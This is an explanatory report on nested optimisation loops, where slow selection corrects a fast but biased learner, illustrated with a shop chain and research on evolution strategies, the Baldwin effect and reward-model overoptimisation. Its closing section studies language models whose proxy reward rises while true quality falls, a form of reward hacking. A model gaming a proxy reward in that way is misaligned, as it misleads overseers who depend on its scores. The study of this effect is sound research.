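# Nested optimisation loops: when slow selection corrects a fast but biased learner

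## What a nested optimisation loop is

A nested optimisation loop consists of two processes of improvement, one running inside the other. The inner process is fast and uses feedback that is frequent and easy to get. The outer process is slow and keeps, copies, changes or discards the products of the inner process according to how they turn out. Examples include animals that learn during their lives while natural selection acts on their species, firms that plan their own business and can go bankrupt, and neural networks whose training settings an engineer revises after each run.

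A chain of shops has all the parts of a nested optimisation loop. Each shop's manager changes prices and promotions every week, keeping a change if sales go up and dropping it if they go down. Once a year the owner of the chain goes through the accounts, closes the least profitable shops and opens new ones modelled on the most profitable, but never tells the managers what to charge.

The manager, who adjusts prices from week to week, is the *inner learner*, and weekly sales are the *inner goal*. The owner's yearly closing and copying of shops is the *outer loop*, and annual profit is the *outer criterion*. One cycle of the outer loop is a *selection round*. The time a shop trades before the owner judges it is its *horizon*. Both last a year in this chain, but they can differ. If an owner reads the accounts every year but waits until a shop has traded for three years before judging it, the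 selection round is one year and the horizon is three.

A manager who chases sales is useful to the owner because sales and profit usually rise together. But a manager can also raise sales by selling milk below cost, and every weekly figure will make this look like a good idea. The weekly routine can't expose the mistake because it includes no information about costs, which appear only in the annual accounts. The question is when the slow yearly judgement corrects the fast weekly error, and when it is too late, too erratic or itself mistaken.

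### Bias and noise

A weekly sales figure can mislead a manager in two ways. Rain on a Saturday empties the shop and makes a good promotion look bad. This is *noise*, and its effect cancels out over many weeks because the rain falls on good and bad promotions alike. Selling milk below cost looks good every week, and another year of sales figures will not change that. This is *bias*, a systematic error that pulls the inner learner away from what the outer criterion favours.

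Suppose a manager wants to know a quantity q, say how much a promotion adds to profit, and each week gives a measurement

m = q + b + e,

where b is the same every week and e is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of n independent measurements has expected value q + b, and its random part has standard deviation σ/√n. A hundred weeks of data cut the noise to a tenth and leave b exactly where it was. The manager only becomes surer of the wrong number.

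The owner has the opposite problem. Annual profit may be an unbiased measure of how profitable a shop's methods are, but it arrives only once a year, and the noise σ may be large because profit also depends on things like roadworks outside the door, a rival opening across the street or a hot summer. An owner with only one set of accounts can easily close a good shop. A slow signal can be unbiased and still very noisy, which people tend to forget when they hear it described as "ground truth".

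A measure is accurate or biased only relative to what it is used to judge. Annual profit accurately measures how much a chain of shops earned that year, but it is a poor guide to whether the chain will exist in ten years, since a shop that puts off mending its roof looks better in this year's accounts. Bias here therefore always means bias relative to a stated outer criterion. Whether that criterion is the right one is a separate question.

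### The two-level formula

Write θ for everything the inner learner adjusts, and φ for everything the outer loop sets. The structure is then:

choose φ to maximise F(θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) is the θ that maximises J(θ; φ).

J is the inner goal and F the outer criterion. The outer loop sets φ, the inner learner improves J as far as it will go under that φ, and the outer loop scores the result by F. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. Lorraine (2023), in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, sets it out as a Stackelberg game, a game in which a leader moves first and a follower replies, and calls θ*(φ) the follower's best response. (Lorraine has both players minimising losses, which changes only the signs.)

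The outer level chooses the settings under which the inner level learns, and the inner level cannot change them during its training. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) stress this asymmetry in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey of methods by which one algorithm improves another.

A bonus scheme is in fact a good way to see the formula at work. Let θ be the depth of the discounts, S(θ) the sales revenue and C(θ) the cost of the goods and promotions. The owner cares about profit, F = S(θ) − C(θ), and pays the manager according to J = S(θ) − φC(θ), so that φ is the weight the scheme puts on costs. If the curves are smooth and have a single peak, the manager deepens the discounts until

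S′(θ) = φC′(θ),

that is, until the extra revenue equals φ times the extra cost. With φ = 0 the manager goes on until a deeper discount brings in no more revenue at all. Profit peaked earlier, at S′ = C′. The gap between those two discounts is the bias. An owner who runs shops with different values of φ and keeps the ones with the best accounts will drift towards φ = 1 without ever knowing what S and C look like. (An owner who saw every cost weekly could simply set φ to 1. The outer loop matters where costs come in late, or where nobody can write down the right J.)

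The formula leaves open how the outer loop improves φ. Hospedales and colleagues list gradient descent, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) and evolutionary search. Gradient descent needs to know how F responds to a small change in φ, and where φ affects F only through the learner, the chain rule gives

dF/dφ = (∂F/∂θ) · (dθ*/dφ).

The difficulty is the last factor, which measures how the end point of learning changes when the settings change. Lorraine notes that it is typically intractable for large networks. Selection doesn't require calculating it. The owner just needs a profit figure for each shop and a way to make new shops that resemble the good ones. Evolution and bankruptcy also work in this cruder way.

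### What the outer loop can set

In Hospedales and colleagues' catalogue, φ can be almost any part of a learning procedure, including the network's design and training data. Three entries matter most for correcting bias, and *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists the same three. The first is a starting point, such as a new shop's opening price list, or network weights that are a few training steps from a good solution to any task in a family. The second is a learning rule, which can be anything from a single step size to a complete procedure for turning feedback into changes. The third is the *reward function*, the rule that turns what happens to a learner into the number it increases, as the bonus scheme does.

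If J has a single peak and the learner always reaches it, the starting point has no effect on where the learner ends up. An owner who can only set opening price lists will then never fix the milk problem, because every manager will return to selling below cost, whichever list they start with. Changing the reward function, by contrast, moves the peak, so the learner ends up somewhere else.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives a machine-learning example in which both levels are explicit. It describes training 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a 3D team video game that awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent has its own function w that converts points into reward, and the inner goal is the expected sum of w(points) over a match, with later rewards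 discounted. The outer criterion is the probability that the agent's team wins. The outer loop raises this probability by changing w and the settings of the learning algorithm through *population-based training*, in which many networks train at once and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst. Agents are rewarded through w rather than directly for winning, and a version of w is kept if agents that learn from it win.

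### When the inner learner stops short

The formula assumes that the inner learner reaches the maximum of J, but few learners do. A manager will not have tried every price by the end of the year, and engineers stop training networks when the budget runs out. In such cases, θ_T(φ, θ₀) replaces θ*(φ) in the formula, where θ_T(φ, θ₀) is the point the learner reaches after T steps, starting from θ₀.

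The horizon T and the starting point now affect which φ scores well. The outer loop will partly favour fast learning, but it can also favour slow learning. For example, a sluggish manager with a bad bonus scheme may outscore an energetic one with the same scheme, because the sluggish manager has not yet gone as far in the wrong direction.

Nested loops also differ in what happens to θ between rounds. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, distinguish a cold start, where the inner learner begins from scratch each time the outer settings change, from a warm start, where it continues from where it was. Cold starts take a lot of computation. Warm starts, according to *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026), significantly cut the number of inner steps needed for a given accuracy. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel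 Optimization* (2023) examines methods whose outer loop learns how much weight to give each training example. These methods need warm starts to be practical, but warm starts push the outer loop towards ignoring most of the examples, which gives worse solutions.

Many inner problems also have more than one best solution. In all seven of the common machine-learning applications that Vicol and colleagues tabulate, the inner problem typically has more parameters than it needs, so many different θ can score equally well on J but differently on F. Which of these θ the inner loop reaches depends on the details of the algorithm, including whether it uses cold or warm starts. In one of their examples, the outer loop positions two artificial data points, the inner loop trains a classifier on them, and F is the classifier's performance on a much larger original dataset whose two classes meet along a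 wavy line. Two points cannot describe that line, but with warm starts the classifier can still end up fitting the original data, because the points move from round to round and the classifier is never reset.

So information about the outer criterion had collected in θ and was missing from the final φ. The same could happen in the shops. A manager who has worked through ten revisions of the bonus scheme may retain something from each, and a newcomer given only the latest version would then not reproduce the results. *Heredity* is the degree to which a copy keeps the traits that got its original copied. It may be low if an owner copies the scheme without the manager's habits, because those habits may be part of why the original shop did well.

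### Two things that look similar

A manager who first changes prices by a pound and then, closer to the best price, by a penny is working at two speeds, but this is not a nested loop because both speeds serve weekly sales. The smaller steps locate the sales peak more exactly, but the shop still sells milk below cost. Ordinary network training is of this kind, however elaborate its schedule of step sizes. Lorraine contrasts it with nested optimisation on the grounds that it updates one set of parameters to minimise one loss. The Capture the Flag agents combine two speeds that serve one objective with a nested loop. Inside each agent, one part of the network runs quickly and another slowly, and both learn from the agent's own internal reward. Population-based training runs outside the agents, more slowly than either part, and selects for winning.

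A hierarchy of command also resembles a nested optimisation loop, but its upper level directs what the lower level does instead of acting on the results. An area manager who orders a shop to cut the price of bread is choosing θ directly and has to know something about bread, whereas an owner who closes shops based on their accounts only has to know how to read accounts. Real companies do both, often through the same person, so the two functions don't always belong to different jobs.

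Copying alone does not make an outer loop either. If the owner started each new shop with an old shop's price list and never checked whether this helped, the chain would be doing what machine learning calls transfer learning. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish this from meta-learning because it has no outer objective for evaluating what gets passed on.

### Ashby, Campbell and Branwen

The idea is older than the machine-learning formula. In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) asked how a mechanical system could come to behave adaptively when nobody had specified the right behaviour in advance. His answer was the *ultrastable* system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces a later definition, in which a primary feedback runs between an organism and its environment, and a second, much slower feedback works intermittently. The second feedback changes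 the organism's internal settings when, and only when, certain variables pass outside given limits. Di Paolo (2006) links the two feedbacks to two kinds of disturbance that Ashby thought many organisms face: frequent small knocks and occasional lasting changes in conditions.

Ashby built a nested optimisation loop called the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent a current to the other three that moved their magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of these connections, the magnets either settled at the centre or kept moving away from it. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a switch stepped to the next of 25 positions, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, which made the magnet unstable. The next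 three switch positions failed to stabilise it, and the fourth succeeded.

Ashby gives the example of an automatic pilot with reversed connections to the ailerons. An ordinary autopilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep doing so. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but the growing deviation would trip switches that changed its settings until one happened to level the plane. The fast process is the aileron control, which has the wrong sign, and the slow process corrects it by changing the settings. This outer loop is very limited. It tests whether a setting works but doesn't compare settings, so it stops at the first one that works, however poor. It also has only one aircraft to search with, so it must find a working setting before the plane crashes.

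The psychologist Donald Campbell, who cited Ashby as a forerunner, arranged such loops in layers. In a paper published after his death (Evolution and Cognition, 1997), he restated a scheme from 1960. It holds that all real gains in fit between a system and its environment come from blind variation and selective retention, which require a source of variation, a consistent selection process and a way of preserving what passes. Earlier rounds of this slow process produced shortcuts around it, and each shortcut runs its own small variation-and-selection process as a substitute for selection by life and death. Sight, for instance, spares an animal from finding obstacles by walking into them.

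Campbell called these stand-ins *vicarious selectors*, after the vicar who stands in for God, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes how they form a nested hierarchy, in which a selector can itself undergo variation and selection by another selector above it. Campbell adds to Ashby an account of where inner goals come from. Natural selection shaped pleasure and pain, which then select behaviours in its place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later mechanisms in Campbell's scheme are more efficient but not necessarily more accurate.

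Campbell also did not think that a history of selection proves fit to any particular thing. One still has to ask what the selection was for. Languages vary, spread and split much as species do, and yet, he wrote in Evolution and Cognition, "in no way is Portuguese adapted to Portugal". Romanian would have served as well there, with a dozen or so loanwords for the cork trade.

This report examines a general thesis from Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which builds on comments by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. The essay proposes that many systems can usefully be described as having two or more levels. The outer level is a slow measure of success, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, which needs many trials but is "ground truth". It trains and constrains a fast inner measure, which needs far fewer trials but may be misguided. Branwen describes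 the trade-off as between "a slow unbiased method and faster but potentially arbitrarily biased methods".

The thesis is partly a way of describing things, which is hard to refute, but it also contains claims that could be false. One is that the outer loop measures the right thing without bias. Another is that when the inner learner goes wrong, the outer loop will "eventually" recover, by altering the failed learners or abandoning them for more successful lineages. Branwen also expects the combination to reach the right goal faster than slow selection would alone. Branwen adds the condition that copying must be sufficiently reliable, and denies that corporations meet it. The essay gives no figure for "eventually", which matters to the owner of the shops because the chain can run out of money first.

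## Why use two loops instead of one

The managers' weekly experiments are useful to an owner who wants profit because the shops' annual accounts contain very little information about what to change. Stopping the experiments and selecting on profit alone would be the simplest plan and would remove the risk of a misleading inner goal, but the owner would then have to rely on those accounts.

Working out which of many decisions caused a result is called *credit assignment*. A shop that changes 100 prices a week makes 5,200 pricing decisions between annual accounts, and then it either stays open or closes. Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* takes the extreme case of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which gives it one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions. The accountant, the location of the headquarters or a war could have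 caused the bankruptcy, and nobody can tell which from a single company. Selection can still assign credit, but only across many companies, where good decisions will be slightly more common among the survivors.

Suppose one decision raises a shop's chance of surviving the year from 50% to 51%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, an owner would have to compare about 20,000 shops that made the decision with 20,000 that did not. The owner could use the same shops to test many decisions at once, but only if the decisions vary independently of each other.

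### How much information a selection round supplies

If the owner keeps the better half of the shops and copies them, this yes-or-no test supplies at most 1 bit of information about each copied design. Keeping the best K of N supplies at most log₂(N/K) bits about each surviving design, so keeping the single best of 1,024 shops supplies at most 10. Luck in the accounts lowers both figures. Each extra bit in the same round doubles the number of shops needed. Ten yearly rounds of keeping the better of two shops also supply at most 10 bits, using 20 shop-years instead of 1,024, but they take ten years instead of one.

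Geneticists have argued about the equivalent limit for natural selection since Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be by chance. Kimura found that information builds up in proportion to the fitness a population loses while it replaces one gene variant with a better one, and estimated a total of about 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, or about one bit every five years. Under Kimura's formula, a variant that spreads from a frequency of p to the whole population adds log₂(1/p) bits, or 10 bits from a start of 1 in 1,024. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) disputes this measure, arguing that a choice between two variants can never be worth more than one bit.

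*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit first published in 1995. If pairs have an average of n offspring, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour cannot grow in the long run by more than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. The limit is 1 bit for four offspring per pair and 3 bits for sixteen.

The physicist David MacKay disputed this in a 1999 paper and later in a textbook. In MacKay's model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. At the start, the number of good bits varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 0.4√G good bits. Sexual reproduction then reshuffles the bits, which restores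 the variation, so the next round can add a similar number. Without reshuffling, the population gains only about 1 bit per generation. In a chain whose shops each have 5,000 prices, each sensible or not, mixing the price lists of good shops would at first correct about 28 prices a year, while copying whole shops with small changes would correct about one.

Worden's main objection to MacKay's model is that fitness does not add up bit by bit. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme, so an individual with most of them right may be no better off than one with none. Worden also objects that only an observer who already knows which bits are good can see MacKay's good bits. Worden concedes that the 1995 argument was not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model.

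A more general result settles part of the dispute. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information as how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. They prove that the gain in one generation is at most

k · N · C,

where N is the population size, k is 1 without sex and 2 when both parents have passed through selection, and C measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce. If exactly half of the population reproduces, C is 1. A population of 1,000 could then gain up to 1,000 bits in a round without sex and 2,000 with it.

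These are upper limits, and harsh selection stays far below them. For a single new gene variant, Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection can accumulate up to N bits per unit of C, while the harshest selection can accumulate only one. Harsh selection mostly affects how quickly the variant spreads rather than whether it spreads. Kimura and Worden reached stricter limits because their calculations leave out chance. So 1 bit per round is the right count for one copied design, but it is not a law for a whole population. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay from the AI safety community, nevertheless presents it as a law for mammals.

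Worden's objection still applies to new parts that work only when complete. MacKay's assumption looks much more reasonable for traits that depend on many genes with small effects, which geneticists find to be common. For an owner who copies whole shops, selection is slow in both cases.

### Three ways to assign credit

The crudest method is selection on final scores. In an *evolution strategy*, a program makes N copies of a network, adds random changes to every weight of each copy, scores the copies and then updates the original:

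θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the list of random changes made to copy i, Zᵢ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and α is the step size. The same number Zᵢ multiplies every entry in εᵢ, so when a copy scores well because of three useful changes, the update also includes a little of all its other changes.

A *policy gradient* method calculates how each weight in the network affects each move, whereas an evolution strategy has to guess which weights mattered. It does this with backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network. Branwen's essay quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of a network that learned the video game Pong. The network plays 100 games of 200 moves each. If it wins 12, the method makes all 2,400 moves in those games more likely and all 17,600 moves in the lost games less likely. A good return early in a lost game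 is therefore treated as a mistake, but good returns occur more often in wins, so these errors average out over thousands of games. Karpathy's network still needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than the built-in opponent.

*Planning with a learned model* also uses information about how actions lead to results. The learner builds a model of its surroundings, simulates a series of actions in it and adjusts them to raise the predicted reward. According to the essay, a planner called PILCO learned to balance a pole on a cart in as few as 10 attempts, while policy gradients can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needed too much computation for much harder problems. The essay also cites a 2017 comparison on Atari games by Tim Salimans and colleagues, in which policy gradients needed between a third and a tenth as many games as an evolution strategy, and an even smaller fraction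 on harder problems.

Bias usually enters when wins are too rare to learn from and designers add a more frequent signal. In Capture the Flag, that signal is points, which an agent can collect while its team loses. The second loop is there to correct the errors this signal introduces. Better credit assignment does not by itself cause bias, since a policy gradient that receives only wins and losses still trains the agent to win. Planning is different, because errors in the model can systematically favour the wrong action.

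### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the claim that selection needs far more data. Qiu and colleagues trained language models with billions of weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They used only 30 altered copies per round, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The evolution strategy raised one model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%. It scored higher than reinforcement learning on all seven models, and Qiu and colleagues report that it also needed fewer samples.

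The advantage was much smaller in later work. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a policy gradient method that generates several answers to each question and makes the words in the better-scoring answers more likely. On Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 78.6% after 300 rounds, and GRPO reached 74.5%. On chemistry questions, the evolution strategy reached 76.5% and GRPO 74.9%.

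*How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports sample counts for another gradient-free method, Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores to choose what to try next. A typical run generated 123,000 answers after its initial trials, compared with 101,000 for GRPO. On one model already specialised in mathematics, Bayesian optimisation passed GRPO's final accuracy with the first batch of 256 answers guided by the statistical model.

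So the old penalty of three to ten times no longer holds for this kind of training. One likely reason is that GRPO, like selection, receives a single score for a whole answer and has to spread it over many words. Another is that gradient descent on large amounts of text had already produced a very good starting point, so selection only had to search near it.

Crude credit assignment can also damage abilities outside the training tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy moved its weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. They attribute most of this distance to a random walk. In directions that do not affect the task, the scores carry no information about the changes, so nothing pulls the weights back, and the squared distance grows in proportion to α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights and T the number of rounds. Accuracy on MMLU,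 a general-knowledge test that was not part of the training, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, the evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had already found such forgetting in smaller models.

### How learning turns a peak into a slope

One reason for an inner loop is that it assigns credit faster. The other is that, on some problems, selection has no fitness differences to act on until animals can learn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in a 1987 simulation, which *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) describes and builds on.

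Each simulated animal has 20 settings, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations gives any advantage. An animal with 19 correct settings does no better than an animal with none, so selection on fixed settings cannot favour animals that are close to the right combination. That combination has to arise by chance, which takes about a thousand generations on average with 1,000 animals per generation and every setting fixed at random.

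Hinton and Nowlan let genes leave some settings open. During its life, an animal tries random values for its open settings. Suppose it gets 1,000 tries, recognises the right combination if it hits it, and has more offspring the earlier it does so. One wrong fixed setting makes success impossible. If all the fixed settings are right, the chances depend on how many are still open:

| Open settings | Average tries needed | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
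|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 8 | 256 | 98% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

Each additional setting that an animal inherits in the right position halves the expected length of its search. An animal that inherits half the settings correctly therefore does better than one that inherits only a few, and selection can favour it. Without learning, only an animal that inherited every setting correctly would have an advantage.

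In the original simulation, each of an animal's 20 settings started open with probability one half, right with probability one quarter and wrong with probability one quarter. The chance that an animal had no wrong settings was (3/4)²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000. An animal with no wrong settings typically had 13 open ones and, allowing for variation around 13, about an 18% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries. A population of 1,000 therefore produced a successful learner about once every two generations even before selection had improved anything, and that learner's offspring inherited its correct settings.

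A random try still has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of hitting the whole combination, because each setting is right with probability 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. But a failed try now takes up a moment of an animal's life instead of the whole life.

Hinton and Nowlan's animals also need to recognise success when they reach it. In the model, their inner signal of success is perfectly reliable, so the learner has no bias. The model therefore shows why a learner helps selection, but not that selection corrects a biased learner.

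### The Baldwin effect and its critics

The simulation is an example of the *Baldwin effect*, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, and if the behaviour stays useful for many generations, selection favours animals that need less learning to acquire it. The behaviour can gradually become inborn. The animals pass on only the genes that made learning quick, not anything they learned.

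Evolution may not make every setting inborn. In the table, going from 10 open settings to 9 saves about 512 tries, but going from 2 to 1 saves only two, so the pressure to make the last settings inborn almost disappears. According to Fernando and colleagues, Ron Keesing and David Stork saw something similar in 1991 when they evolved the starting weights of networks that learned to read digits. Too much learning slowed evolution because networks did well from any starting point, while too little failed to smooth out the slope.

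In 2015 Mauro Santos, Eörs Szathmáry and José Fontanari argued that the speed-up Hinton and Nowlan reported was an illusion. They started with half of the settings right, half wrong and none open, and found that evolution without learning took as many generations on average to reach the solution as evolution with learning. Hinton and Nowlan had used different starting frequencies. Fontanari and Santos returned to the model in 2017 with the original frequencies and found that learning did make evolution significantly faster. So the criticism limits the result but doesn't overturn it, and how much learning speeds up evolution depends on the starting frequencies.

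Blind guessing in a puzzle with 20 settings is very different from real learning. Fernando and colleagues tested the effect on neural networks that learn by gradient descent. In one task, a network had to fit a wavy curve from ten points after only five training steps, with a different curve each time. Evolution chose the starting weights, which networks passed on without the changes made by training. The network came to produce a wave even before training, and the results were about as good as those of MAML, a method that uses gradients to calculate good starting weights. MAML needed less data in simple cases, but it cannot handle settings that have no gradient.

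In another experiment, simulated cheetahs had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. They learned to do both when each episode began from the inherited weights, but got stuck running backwards when the learned weights carried over to the next episode and to the offspring, as in a warm start. This experiment had only five runs, too few to say how large the difference is. Evolution favoured high learning rates in it, so the cheetahs kept their ability to learn, and neither direction could become inborn because both were needed. Carrying the weights over worked better on a different task, where the target speed rose a little with each episode, because the previous episode's solution was then a good place to start.

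Midler and Vazquez (2026) report a larger gain in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Without evolution, a network needed 1,597 passes through the training data to learn a set of facts about plants and animals. A network whose ancestors had been selected for 4,000 generations on how well they did after training needed 148, even though selection had not lowered its error before training. The journal eLife called the evidence incomplete and questioned how far the models differ from earlier ones.

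### When an outer loop is not worth its cost

Saving 1,449 passes hardly justifies 4,000 generations if the network learns the task only once. If an outer loop uses 100 times as much compute as an ordinary training run and reduces the compute for each later run by 90%, it takes about 111 later runs to save as much compute as the loop used. If the loop uses 1,000 times as much, it takes over 1,100. A laboratory that wants one good network won't do enough later runs to recover that compute, whereas the results of evolution are reused in billions of animals.

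That multiple of 100 to 1,000 comes from Kumaresan (2026), in *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, where it is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. Kumaresan proposes a test to run before building any outer loop. The engineer first tries several cheap methods on the measure that will finally count, then calculates

R = s / G.

G is the largest improvement from any of the low-compute methods, and s is the largest from a single-shot method, which computes a statistic once, such as the size of each weight's gradient, and acts on it without searching. If R is 90% or more, the engineer skips the outer loop.

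One of Kumaresan's two cases concerned which small fraction of a network's weights to leave adjustable. Choosing the weights by gradient size did better than adjusting all of them, so R was about 1. The test took 50 to 70 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 400 or more for the evolutionary search. In the other case, a laboratory had built the outer loop, but a breakdown of the results showed that the improvement came from a fixed change in the network's design, with no detectable contribution from evolution.

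The rule has a serious gap because G does not include the outer loop. Suppose the best single-shot method gains 5 points, no other low-compute method gains more, and an evolutionary search would have gained 30. R is then 1, so the engineer skips the search. Nobody ran the search for the adjustable weights, so its gain there is unknown. A later check is more convincing because it compares low-compute methods with random search at ten times the computing budget, the amount an outer loop would have used. The task was to choose eight worked examples for a prompt, and the low-compute method reached 76.2% accuracy, against 78.5% for random search. All of this evidence comes from a single laboratory, and the 90% threshold is a convention.

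Kumaresan suggests that an outer loop is worth building only for something the inner learner cannot reach, and has found no real task that meets this condition. However, the inner learners in both main cases were already improving something close to the final measure, so there was little bias to remove. The shops have more bias to remove, since they lose money on milk. Even so, the owner should first try deducting costs from the bonus in a few shops and check the accounts after a year, which is much cheaper than closing and copying shops for a decade.

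## What the inner learner should aim at

If the owner paid managers a share of profit instead of sales, they would stop selling milk below cost, but they would still make systematic mistakes. One manager might hold a half-price coffee week every month because profit jumps that week, without looking at the next three weeks, when customers buy less coffee because they are drinking what they stored. Another might raise the price of nappies because the extra margin outweighs the few lost nappy sales, without noticing that the parents who left now buy all their groceries elsewhere.

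Bias can therefore come from three sources that more data of the same kind will not correct: a wrong inner goal (sales instead of profit), too short a time horizon (one week instead of a month) or a limited model of the world (one product at a time).

An owner can correct a manager's wrong goal by changing the reward function. This can sometimes also compensate for a manager who plans only a short way ahead or has a limited model, which is useful when the owner can't find a better manager. To do this, the reward function may have to differ from profit.

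### Goodhart's law in a measured case

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, weekly sales may be a reasonable guide to a shop's health until the owner starts paying managers for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this effect and traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy and to a 1969 paper by Donald Campbell, the psychologist who described nested selectors.

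Gao and colleagues studied the *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and so supplies the inner goal for training a language model. To see where such a network goes wrong, researchers need to know the true preferences throughout training, and human judgements are expensive. The team therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and recorded the scores from both reward models.

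They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods move the answers away from where they started. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. As d grew, the small reward model's score went on rising, while the true score rose and then fell. It followed the curves

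R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α reflects the early gain and β how strongly further optimisation eats into it. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

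*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model answers a question in one of three ways. It gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time and C 2% of the time, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model partly responds to an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For 98% of what the model writes, the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Applying best-of-n sampling to these numbers gives the following averages:

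| Answers to choose from | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four answers to choose from, the reward model mostly just avoids B, which is an improvement. With 100, C appears in 87% of cases, and the reward model picks it whenever it does.

Random errors in a reward model would not produce this fall. Suppose the errors vary from answer to answer, have nothing to do with quality and follow a normal distribution, as quality does. An answer that scores one point above average is then, on average,

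Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points better. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true score rises more slowly than the reward model's score, but it never turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, for instance, and go on preferring longer answers long after the extra length has stopped helping.

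*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for certain families of distributions. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme quality, optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores increasingly go to the options that the measure overrates most.

Newer work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. To measure how much extra data helps, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the truth and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true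 score rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not fit. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows only with log M.

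The early improvement can also be absent. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning raised its proxy reward from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed near zero.

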